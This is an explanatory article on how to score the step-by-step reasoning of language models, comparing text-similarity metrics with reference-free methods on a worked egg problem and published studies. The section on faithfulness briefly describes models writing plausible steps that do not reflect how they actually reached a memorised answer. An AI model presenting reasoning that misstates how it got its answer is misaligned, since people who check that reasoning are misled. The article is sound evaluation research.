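# Scoring step-by-step reasoning without a reference solution, compared with text-similarity scores

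## Reasoning chains and the ways they go wrong

A reasoning chain is the sequence of written steps that a language model produces before or with its answer to a question. In 2022, researchers found that models do better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contains worked examples or tells them to think step by step. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), developers have trained "reasoning models" to write such steps without a special prompt since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The steps can be sound or unsound whether or not the answer is correct, so researchers score them separately. Developers can use these scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem and to train models. Some scoring methods compare the chain with a human-written solution. Others need only the problem and the chain, so they can be used when nobody has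 written a solution.

### Steps, sources and references

The names of the parts vary from paper to paper. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the terms query, reasoning trace and answer. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early suite of automatic scores from Meta AI, uses source, hypothesis and reference. The source is the problem statement and any passage supplied with it. The hypothesis is the reasoning chain, with the final answer as its last step. The reference is a solution, written by a person or supplied with a dataset, that the evaluator treats as correct.

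A step is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence or a paragraph, but it isn't always obvious where one step ends and the next begins. In *ProcessBench*, a collection of model-written maths solutions with expert error labels, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions had a line break after every fragment while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. They used a language model to redo the breaks before anyone labelled the steps. How a solution is divided also affects its average score, because one bad step in three lowers the average much more than one bad step in ten.

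A metric is reference-free when it computes its score from the source and the chain alone. Its developers may still use references before scoring, as Golovneva and colleagues did when they tuned the model behind several of their scores on datasets that contain human-written steps.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and entailment models

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word, a sentence or a longer text. A neural network produces the list and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where the arrows for "nine eggs remain" and "she has nine eggs left" point in nearly the same direction.

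Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b, it is cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and -1 for opposite directions. For example, the two-dimensional embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The score measures how close two sentences are in meaning, as the network has encoded it, but not whether one sentence follows from the other.

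An entailment model classifies that second relation. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "The owner eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4," then "The owner uses 7 eggs" follows, "The owner uses no eggs" contradicts it, and "The owner has a dog" does neither. Many entailment models are cross-encoders, meaning that a single network processes both texts together, whereas an embedding model can encode each text separately.

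### A worked example

One small word problem is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Hens lay 16 eggs a day. The owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much does she earn a day? |
| Reference | She uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs. She has 16 - 7 = 9 eggs left. She earns 9 * 2 = 18 dollars. |
| Chain A | She uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs. She has 16 - 7 = 8 eggs left. She earns 8 * 2 = 16 dollars. |
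| Chain B | 16 - 3 = 13 eggs remain after breakfast. 13 - 4 = 9 remain after baking. Selling 9 at 2 dollars each brings in 18. |
| Chain C | She uses 3 + 4 = 8 eggs. She has 16 - 8 = 9 eggs left. She earns 9 * 2 = 18 dollars. |

Chain A repeats the reference almost word for word, but a subtraction error in its second step makes the final answer wrong. Chain B subtracts the eggs one use at a time, in different wording from the reference, and makes no errors. Chain C makes two errors, 3 + 4 = 8 and 16 - 8 = 9. The first takes away one egg too many and the second adds it back, so the chain still reaches the correct answer of 18 dollars.

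The last step of Chain A is hard to label because it follows correctly from the line before it (eight times two is sixteen), but the owner does not earn 16 dollars. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of steps after a first error debatable, and they ask only where the earliest error is. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a stricter approach, in which the dataset keeps each chain only up to its first wrong step.

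### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A grader who looks only at the final number gives Chains B and C the same mark. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the correctness of the answer and the correctness of the reasoning as separate yes-or-no variables, which gives four possible outcomes. Both are right in Chain B and both are wrong in Chain A, while Chain C has a right answer but wrong reasoning. The fourth outcome is right reasoning with a wrong answer, as in a chain that followed the reference's three steps but ended with "16 dollars". This outcome seems rare, since Zheng and colleagues found it in fewer than 1% of their solutions, which they discarded.

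Chain C is invented, but models have produced many chains like it on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, all written by open-weight Qwen and Llama models from 2024, and asked annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the earliest error in each. They found the following among the solutions with right final answers.

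| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions | With an error in the steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Lee and Hockenmaier, among others, quote the last figure. It is a percentage of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer, not of all solutions. Eight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families wrote them. The annotators counted a missing justification as an error, so some of the 259 solutions may be incomplete rather than false. The team also discarded about 30% of all solutions because annotators could not agree on them, and they disagreed most often on the hardest problems. The rise with difficulty is probably more reliable than any single percentage in the table.

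Correct answers with invalid reasoning chains also appear in settings where a program can check every step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on small models trained on synthetic grade-school problems. Among correct answers, 0.5% had invalid chains on problems of 15 operations, 7.5% on problems of 20 and 31.6% on problems of 23. A correct answer was good evidence of a valid chain only on problems about as long as those in training.

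Stronger models with similar answer accuracy can differ in how often valid reasoning supports their correct answers. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad contestants checked the proofs behind correct final answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had scored about equally on answers alone, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

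In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. This is well below 51.8%, but the two figures measure different things. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim as an error, even one that did not affect the result, but did not count a plausible claim as false merely because it was unproved. Their labels are also uncertain. The physicists and language models that labelled the solutions agreed on whether an error was present in 79.3% of the cases both covered, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions.

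Other rules for counting errors would give different totals. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts jumps in reasoning and conceptual errors, but lets annotators overlook minor slips that don't affect the final answer. An annotator might pass Chain C under that rule. Comparing two published rates of "right answer, wrong reasoning" therefore requires checking how each paper defines an error.

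Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted a small Qwen model's solutions that reached correct answers through flawed reasoning into six patterns. Chain C comes closest to what they call numerical coincidence. In their example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. The most frequent pattern, with 34 instances, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears after a confused passage that does not lead to it.

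Mang and colleagues then tried larger models on 32 questions, chosen because the small model never reached the right answer through sound reasoning. GPT-5 reached the right answer through unsound reasoning in 4 cases out of 29, and o4-mini did so in 12 out of 25. Because of how the questions were chosen, these results are a poor guide to ordinary rates, but they show that larger models can also reach right answers through unsound reasoning.

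Whether these errors matter depends on how the chain is used. Chain C is adequate for a person who wants only the daily takings, but a program that extracts the number of used eggs from it will record 8 instead of 7. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) names debugging, education and tool-using agents as uses in which one wrong intermediate step can do damage even when the final answer is right.

### Nine types of error

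Scoring a reasoning chain requires deciding what counts as a fault. Golovneva and colleagues read explanations written by GPT-3 and other early models and identified nine types of fault. The examples here apply their definitions to the egg problem.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Faulty or unconventional grammar | "She have 9 egg leaving." |
| Factuality | A detail about an object or a named entity does not match the source | "The hens lay 18 eggs a day." |
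| Hallucination | Information that is absent from the source and is irrelevant or wrong | "She gives 2 eggs to a neighbour." |
| Redundancy | Information that may be true but is not needed for the answer | "She bakes with one more egg than she eats." |
| Repetition | A paraphrase of an earlier step | "She has 9 eggs left. So 9 eggs remain." |
| Missing step | The chain lacks something it needs to reach the correct answer | "She has 16 - 7 = 9 eggs left. The answer is 9." |
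| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or do not form a connected story | "She sells all the remaining eggs. She keeps 2 of the remaining eggs." |
| Commonsense | The chain lacks a relation that belongs to general knowledge | "She can still sell the eggs she ate, so she sells 16 - 4 = 12." |
| Arithmetic | A wrong calculation | "16 - 7 = 8" |

Some types of error matter much more than others. A chain with a grammar error or a repetition can still be a good argument, while a single arithmetic error usually ruins it. A score that averages across the types can therefore rank a sound but clumsily written chain below a fluent one whose reasoning is wrong.

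The list also has gaps, and Golovneva and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. For example, dividing by x without checking for zero does not clearly fit any category. The closest is "missing step", but a chain with that fault is defined as lacking something it needs to reach the correct answer, and the solutions that Mang and colleagues studied all had the correct answer. Later researchers have extended the scheme. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites both ROSCOE and the survey by Lee and Hockenmaier, and adds two categories for faults in the structure of a chain.

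### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier instead define four criteria for a good step. A step is grounded if it agrees with the source, and valid if it follows correctly from the source and the earlier steps. It is coherent if everything it relies on has already appeared, and it has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer. A step may fail several criteria at once, but it can also meet some and fail others, as the egg problem shows.

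The second step of Chain A, "She has 16 - 7 = 8 eggs left", is grounded because the 16 matches the source and the 7 matches the previous step, but it is invalid because the subtraction is wrong. A step can also be valid but ungrounded. If a chain began "The hens lay 18 eggs" and continued "18 - 7 = 11 eggs are left", the second step would follow from the first, but the 18 would not match the source, which has 16 eggs.

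Without its first sentence, the reference solution opens with "She has 16 - 7 = 9 eggs left." This step is still valid, since a reader can work out the 7 from the source, but it is not coherent, because no earlier step derives the 7. How much a chain must spell out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier point to a trivial statement about parts and wholes that one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another did not. Many authors treat coherence as a kind of validity, and ROSCOE's "coherency", which covers contradictions between steps, overlaps more with what the survey calls validity.

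"She eats 3 * 7 = 21 eggs a week" is valid but has no utility, because the problem doesn't ask about weeks. The second step of Chain C, "16 - 8 = 9", is the opposite case. It is false, but it brings the chain back to the right number of eggs. Some researchers measure utility as the probability of reaching the correct answer from a given point. The false step scores very well on that measure, since only one multiplication is left. Others measure utility as progress along a known correct solution, and they would have to decide whether to credit the 9 or reject the equation that produced it.

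Both measures depend on knowing the correct answer or a correct solution, so a reference-free metric can at best estimate utility. It can more directly assess informativeness, which is whether a step adds something new that helps derive the chain's own answer. The last step of Chain A is informative because it produces the chain's answer of 16 dollars, but it has no utility because the correct answer is 18.

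Some metrics use a strong version of validity, which requires a step to follow from what precedes it, and others use a weak version, which only requires that the step not contradict anything. For example, "The owner paints the henhouse" is valid only in the weak sense.

Dimensions of reasoning quality that are defined separately may still receive similar scores. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded chains on four similar dimensions: faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The first three grades had rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, and only factuality, meaning agreement with the problem, varied independently. The correlations alone do not show whether chains that fail in one of the three respects tend to fail in the others, or whether the grading model did not distinguish the three.

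### Two meanings of "faithful"

Many papers call a good reasoning chain "faithful", but they use the word in two senses. In the first, a chain is faithful if it agrees with the text it is supposed to rest on. ROSCOE's "faithfulness" scores, which compare steps with sentences of the source, use this sense, as does *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step against a supplied context. Lee and Hockenmaier find that authors commonly extend this sense to include consistency with earlier steps, so that it covers validity as well as groundedness. In the second sense, a chain is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* draws on both senses by defining faithfulness as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts.

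A chain can be faithful in either sense without being faithful in the other. Suppose the egg problem was in a model's training data and the model has in effect stored the answer 18. It may then write Chain B, in which every line agrees with the source, even though the 18 did not come from those lines. Mang and colleagues offer some evidence that this can happen. They had their small model answer competition problems without any written reasoning, and the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems on which the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other kinds of unsound solution. They suspect memorised answers but have not ruled out every other cause.

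Other experiments also suggest that a model can perform well without correct or readable reasoning steps. Quanta Magazine describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, in which replacing correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. It also describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots replaced readable steps. These results come from particular models and tasks, and researchers disagree about how far they apply to the largest systems.

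ROSCOE, entailment checks and the other metrics that score a written chain take only text as input. They can detect that 16 - 8 is not 9, but they cannot show whether the model got its answer of 18 from that line or already had it before it started writing. With commercial models, the text may be only a summary of the reasoning, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of their reasoning models. In that case, the score applies to the summary and not to the raw chain.

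## Comparing a chain with a reference solution

When a reference solution exists, the simplest way to score a reasoning chain is to measure how closely it resembles that solution. Researchers in translation and summarisation built programs to do this long before language models wrote out reasoning. They had thousands of outputs to grade, few human graders, and a human-written text to compare each output with. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes similarity to a reference as a proxy for quality. The proxy is reasonable for translation, because a good translation has the same meaning as the reference and one badly chosen word usually does limited damage. It is less well suited to reasoning chains, where one wrong digit can make every later line wrong.

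### How the measures work

IBM researchers published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It computes the fraction of n-grams (sequences of n words) in the output that also occur in the reference, for n from one to four. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.

ROUGE is a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for summaries. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output that appears in the reference. ROUGE began as a measure of recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output, but people now often report F1, which combines the two. ROUGE-1 compares single words. If a word w occurs c(w) times in the chain and r(w) times in the reference, then:

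- overlap = the sum over all words w of min(c(w), r(w))
- precision = overlap / number of words in the chain
- recall = overlap / number of words in the reference
- ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × overlap / (words in the chain + words in the reference)

ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L replaces the overlap with the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

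BERTScore, from 2020, replaces exact matches with similar meanings. A neural network gives every token (a word or part of a word) an embedding that depends on the words around it. Each token in one text is then paired with the most similar token in the other. For chain tokens h₁ … hₘ and reference tokens r₁ … rₖ:

- precision = (1/m) × the sum over i of the highest cos(hᵢ, rⱼ) for any j
- recall = (1/k) × the sum over j of the highest cos(rⱼ, hᵢ) for any i
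- BERTScore F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE counts only two matching words between "nine eggs remain" and "nine eggs are left". BERTScore also matches "remain" with "left", since their embeddings are similar.

Google researchers released BLEURT, a network trained to grade text, in 2020. They trained it first on artificially altered sentences and then on human ratings of translations. It takes the reference and the output together and produces one number, so testing is the only way to find out which errors it penalises.

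BARTScore, from 2021, uses BART, a network that generates one text from another. The score is the log-probability that BART would produce the chain when given the reference:

BARTScore = the sum over t of wₜ × log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the reference, yₜ is the chain's token at position t, and the weights wₜ are normally equal. The result is negative, and values closer to zero are better. A wrong number lowers the score if BART assigns it a low probability, but the score also depends on the probabilities of all the other tokens.

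### ROUGE on the egg problem

Standard ROUGE software discards everything except letters and digits before counting tokens. That leaves 19 tokens each in the egg problem's reference, Chain A and Chain C, and 22 in Chain B.

Chain A replaces the reference's two 9s with 8s and its 18 with 16. It shares the other 16 tokens, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 16 / (19 + 19) = 0.84. Chain C replaces only the reference's two 7s with 8s, so it shares 17 tokens and scores 0.89. Chain B, the only correct one, shares nine tokens (16, 3, 4, 2, 18, two 9s, "eggs" and "dollars") and scores 2 × 9 / (22 + 19) = 0.44.

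| | Reasoning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | wrong, wrong answer | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Chain B | correct | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Chain C | wrong, right answer | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Both faulty chains score about twice as high on ROUGE-1 as Chain B, the correct one, and the gap is wider on the other two versions of ROUGE. Chain B shares no pair of neighbouring tokens with the reference, so its ROUGE-2 score is zero. On all three scores, any pass mark low enough to accept Chain B would also accept the faulty chains.

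The software drops the operator signs, so a chain that reads "She uses 3 - 4 = 7 eggs. She has 16 + 7 = 9 eggs left" and then continues like the reference gets a perfect 1.00 on all three versions. Counting the signs as tokens would fix that fault but wouldn't change the order of the three chains, whose ROUGE-1 scores would be 0.88 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.92 for C.

### Overlap measures tested with true references

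Golovneva and colleagues tested the same measures on a much larger scale in an appendix to the ROSCOE paper. They took step-by-step solutions from six datasets, inserted a known error into each of half of them, and left the rest unchanged. They compared every chain with its original solution. The figures below are Somers' D, a rank correlation that equals 1 when every sound chain scores higher than every faulty one.

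| Dataset | Content | ROUGE-1, -2 and -L | BERTScore | BLEURT | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | science explanations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProofWriter | puzzles with facts and rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| EQASC | everyday factual questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
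| ASDiv | one-equation word problems | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

These results seem to contradict the egg problem because the test was easy. Each figure is for the type of error that the measure detected best, so a measure can score 1.00 here and still miss other errors completely. The sound chains were also exact copies of their references. A copy gets the highest possible ROUGE or BERTScore, so an altered chain scores lower if the measure registers the change at all. The test contained no chain like Chain B, which is correct but worded differently.

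The results by type of error are more informative. The next table gives them for MATH, where Golovneva and colleagues inserted eleven kinds of error. The last column is Reasoning Alignment, one of several ROSCOE scores that use a reference. It measures how similar each step of the chain is to the closest reference step, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and averages these similarities over the chain. The column shows the version with an off-the-shelf embedding model.

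| Inserted error | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT | BARTScore | Reasoning Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repeated | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Unrelated step added | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Step removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| All steps shuffled | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Two steps swapped | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
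| Step negated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Grammar error | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| One number changed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Numbers shuffled | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| One operator changed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Operators shuffled | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

ROUGE detects added, removed or repeated steps because these errors add or remove whole sentences. It cannot detect a changed operator. Its correlation is exactly zero for both operator errors in all three arithmetic datasets, which is what would happen if the software discarded the operator signs. BLEURT does badly on almost every error in MATH except missing steps, perhaps because it was trained on ordinary sentences. On EQASC, which is ordinary prose, it detects negated steps almost perfectly (0.98, compared with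 0.16 on MATH).

Reasoning Alignment has nearly the opposite weaknesses to ROUGE-L. It detects changed operators but misses repeated, removed or reordered steps, because each remaining step still has an exact counterpart in the reference. A companion score, Missing Step, checks each reference step against the chain and uses the worst match. It reaches 0.99 on removed steps.

### Why resemblance is a poor guide to validity

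Several separate causes produce the result in the egg problem, and a remedy for one often leaves the others in place.

An error often changes a single token. One wrong number lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.05 in a 19-token chain and by about 0.005 in a 200-token chain. Golovneva and colleagues give a similar explanation for why ROUGE did better in their test on errors that changed a lot of the wording than on small changes within a step. Even a tiny drop was enough to reveal an error in that test, since nothing else lowered the scores. When models write their own chains, ordinary differences in wording lower the scores of sound solutions by far more than 0.05, as Chain B shows, and these larger drops hide the effect of a wrong digit.

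ROUGE-1 also counts every token equally. Changing "She earns" to "She makes" in the last line of the reference would lower the score to 18/19, or 0.95, and so would changing 18 dollars to 81 at the end of that line. BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare words more weight, but common words can also be important to the argument. The 7 in "3 + 4 = 7" is a common token, and the rest of the solution depends on it.

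ROUGE-1 ignores the order of the steps, so the reference solution with its steps reversed, from the 18 dollars to the 7 eggs, would score 1.00. In the experiment, its correlations for shuffled and swapped steps were indeed zero in all four datasets where Golovneva and colleagues tried them. ROUGE-L does depend on order, and it detected nearly all of these changes. However, it lowers the score for any change of order, whether or not the change harms the argument. In the egg problem, a chain that uses the 7 before deriving it has a gap in its coherence, while a chain that subtracts the baking eggs before the breakfast eggs has no fault. None of the overlap measures can tell these cases apart, because none represents which steps depend on which.

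Ito and colleagues point out that people can express the same information in many ways, none of them necessarily better than the rest, so reference-based scores depend heavily on the number and quality of the references. Correct solutions to a reasoning problem can also differ in method and step size. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych labelled model-written solutions by hand and found that about 20% of the steps had no single counterpart and had to be checked against two or more other steps or sentences.

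The usual remedy is to collect several references and score each chain against the one it matches best. If Chain B became a second reference in the egg problem, its score would rise to 1.00. Chains A and C would still score 0.84 and 0.89 because they resemble the first reference. Extra references can raise the scores of sound solutions that use a different method, but they don't lower the scores of faulty solutions that resemble a reference.

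Finally, embeddings tend to place a sentence near its negation. "She can sell the remaining eggs" and "She cannot sell the remaining eggs" are about the same subject and share nearly all their words, so BERTScore matches every token except one with an almost identical token. The ROSCOE test with true references can't show how near the two sentences are, because it counted any drop below a perfect score as a detection. Comparing steps with the question instead of the reference is more informative. On EQASC, a similarity score of this kind, built on two off-the-shelf embedding models, separated negated steps from sound ones poorly (correlations of 0.08 and 0.31). After Golovneva and colleagues trained one of the models with altered solutions as counterexamples, the correlation rose to 0.91. An embedding model can learn to distinguish a sentence from its negation, at least when its training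 includes the same kind of alteration, but ordinary training does not ensure this.

### Results on chains that models wrote

Inserted errors are artificial, so Golovneva and colleagues also asked five expert annotators to judge chains that language models had produced. The two datasets with references were GSM8K, with 200 chains for grade-school maths problems, and e-SNLI, with 151 chains that explain whether one sentence follows from another.

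| Measure, compared with the reference | GSM8K: overall quality | GSM8K: missing steps | e-SNLI: overall quality | e-SNLI: missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| BLEURT | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

The GSM8K figures are respectable, and ROUGE-L, the simplest measure in the table, has the highest. Grade-school problems probably suit it because there are few sensible ways to solve them, and an early mistake usually changes several later numbers, each of which lowers the overlap a little more. All four measures are fairly good at finding missing steps in both datasets, which fits the results for removed steps in the artificial test. An overlap measure is a quick first check when solutions follow a fixed pattern and the main worry is that a chain leaves something out.

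The e-SNLI results are much weaker. A typical e-SNLI reference is one short sentence, such as "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", and a model can word the same point in many other ways. On errors of logic, ROUGE-L's correlation was negative (-0.35), so chains with such errors tended to resemble the reference more than chains without them. Only 17 of the 151 chains contained such an error, so the size of the correlation is uncertain.

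Some of ROSCOE's reference-based scores did better on GSM8K. The best was its Hallucination score, which is based on the step that worst matches both the problem and the reference. It reached 0.81 for overall quality with an off-the-shelf embedding model, but only 0.47 with the embedding model the team had trained on altered solutions. The extra training that helped with inserted errors seems to have hurt here, so readers of a paper that reports a "ROSCOE score" need to know which embeddings it used.

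### Errors in the references

Every comparison so far has assumed that the reference is right. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) tested that assumption on P-FOLIO, a dataset of logic puzzles with human-written derivations. Each step of a derivation makes a claim and cites the premises or earlier steps that are supposed to support it. The puzzles come with formal-logic translations of their premises and conclusions but not of the steps, so Ansari and Liza had the language model o3-mini translate the steps, with instructions to reproduce mistakes and not repair them. For each step, the logic solver Z3 then looked for a situation in which the cited support is true and the claim is false. If there is none, the claim follows from its support.

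Of the 386 derivations checked, 202 (52.3%) met every criterion, meaning that every translated step followed from its cited support and the derivation established the intended answer. The counts for single steps do not support the conclusion that almost half of the references contain bad reasoning.

| Result of the check | Steps |
|---|---|
| Claim follows from the support it cites | 1,075 |
| Claim follows from the puzzle's full premises, but not from the support it cites | 191 |
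| Human reasoning error | 21 |
| Error in the automatic translation | 11 |
| Error in the dataset's own formal version of the puzzle | 7 |
| Total checked by the solver | 1,305 |

Of the 230 steps that failed the initial check, 191 made claims that followed from the full set of premises. In most of those 191, the writer had cited too few premises. In one puzzle, the conclusion is that some German politician belonged to two parliaments. The writer cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt belonged to both, but left out the premise that he was a German politician.

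Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 of them to human reasoning. In one of these, the premise is that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it is neither, which does not follow. A model that avoided this mistake would have disagreed with the reference.

The 21 confirmed errors are 1.6% of the steps that the solver checked. Even if each one occurred in a different derivation, they would affect only 5.4% of the 386. Ansari and Liza warn against treating 52.3% as a measure of how well people reason. A derivation could also fail because it cited a step missing from the released data, or because of a faulty translation.

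The true number of reasoning errors may be somewhat higher than 21. Another 143 steps had no usable translation, 66 more never reached the solver, and a translation that changes a step's meaning can let a bad step pass. Ansari and Liza inspected 50 of the steps that had passed and found that 46 were translated faithfully. The 386 derivations are also a selected group, because the researchers excluded 354 puzzles for which the dataset's formal premises did not support its own label, along with puzzles whose answer was "uncertain". The study covers one dataset of formal puzzles and does not measure how much these flaws distort models' scores.

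Both kinds of flaw can still distort an overlap score. If a reference leaves out a premise, a chain that includes it has words the reference lacks, which lowers its precision. If a reference contains a false step, repeating that step raises a chain's score. If Chain C were the reference for the egg problem, it would score 1.00, and a chain that correctly wrote 3 + 4 = 7 would score lower.

When no human-written solution exists, some evaluators have another model write one and compare outputs with it. Ito and colleagues call such texts pseudo-references and note that their quality strongly affects the evaluation. Any mistakes in the model-written solution become part of the standard.

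### Using a reference as a guide

References still have advantages. A reference specifies the intended answer, so directly comparing final answers is enough to reject Chain A, although its ROUGE-1 score is 0.84. A reference also shows how the author meant an ambiguous question and which intermediate results a complete solution needs. Missing steps are hard to detect without one. Golovneva and colleagues report that their reference-free scores did not consistently detect removed steps across datasets, while their reference-based scores covered every type of inserted error.

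A language model can use a reference solution without rewarding similar wording. In SPARE, Rizvi and colleagues gave a model the question, the reference, the chain to be checked, a set of guidelines and five worked examples. For each step in the chain, the model first identifies any relevant sentences of the question, steps of the reference or other steps of the chain. It then explains its assessment, names the type of any error and labels the step correct or incorrect. It assesses the whole chain in a single pass.

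The guidelines allow for solutions that divide the work differently. In Chain B, the step "16 - 3 = 13 eggs remain after breakfast" has no counterpart in the reference, but the model can check it against the problem's statement that the owner eats 3. The next step, "13 - 4 = 9 remain after baking", reaches the reference's 9 eggs by a different calculation. In Chain C, "3 + 4 = 8" contradicts the reference's first step. A judge that followed the guidelines would therefore pass Chain B and fail Chain C, the reverse of the ROUGE ranking.

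Rizvi and colleagues compared the labels from Llama 3 8B, a small model, with their own manual labels for 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions. The model's labels matched 87.5% of the manual step labels on GSM8K and 76.2% on MATH. An earlier method, which matches each step to a single reference step without a written explanation, reached 75.6% on GSM8K, though in a different study. Another method uses only the reference's final answer. It completes the solution many times from each step and counts how often the answer is right. This method did about as well as SPARE on both datasets but needed more than twice as many tokens on MATH.

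When the model in SPARE marked a step as wrong, it was right 82% to 83% of the time, but it missed about three in ten of the faulty steps. The comparison did not include the same model working without a reference, so the results do not show how much the reference contributed. The team also used only clean references. They expect a mistake in a reference to affect only the steps that the model matches to it, but they left testing this to later work.

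A language model that is given the reference solution can still grade by resemblance. *SciVQR* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,254 science questions with images, and about 46% of the questions have solutions by experts. GPT-4o compared models' reasoning with a selection of these solutions and gave marks out of ten for faithfulness, informativeness, redundancy, hallucination and missing steps. The overall score is the plain average of the five marks.

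That average doesn't always show how two models differ. MiMo-VL-7B, a small reasoning model, scored 5.6 overall and GPT-4o scored 6.2, although MiMo-VL-7B answered more of the benchmark's questions correctly (69.2% against 60.7%). GPT-4o's lead comes entirely from redundancy, where it scored 7.8 and MiMo-VL-7B scored 3.6. MiMo-VL-7B matched or beat GPT-4o on the other four criteria.

A more basic problem is that Guo and colleagues define faithfulness as alignment between the model's steps and the ground-truth solution. This is a third meaning of the word, besides agreement with the source and agreement with the computation that produced the answer. By this definition, Chain B could lose marks for reaching nine eggs by a different route from the reference, and if the reference contained a mistake, a chain that copied it could keep those marks.

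## Testing whether a metric detects errors

The correlations and agreement rates in the comparison with references came from tests of the metrics themselves. Researchers call such a test a meta-evaluation. It has four stages:

1. Obtain reasoning chains with known faults, either by inserting errors into correct chains or by having people mark the errors in chains that models wrote.
2. Score every chain with the metric, keeping the labels hidden.
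3. Measure how well the scores separate the faulty chains from the sound ones.
4. Repeat the measurement on data that played no part in building the metric or choosing its settings.

### Chains with inserted errors

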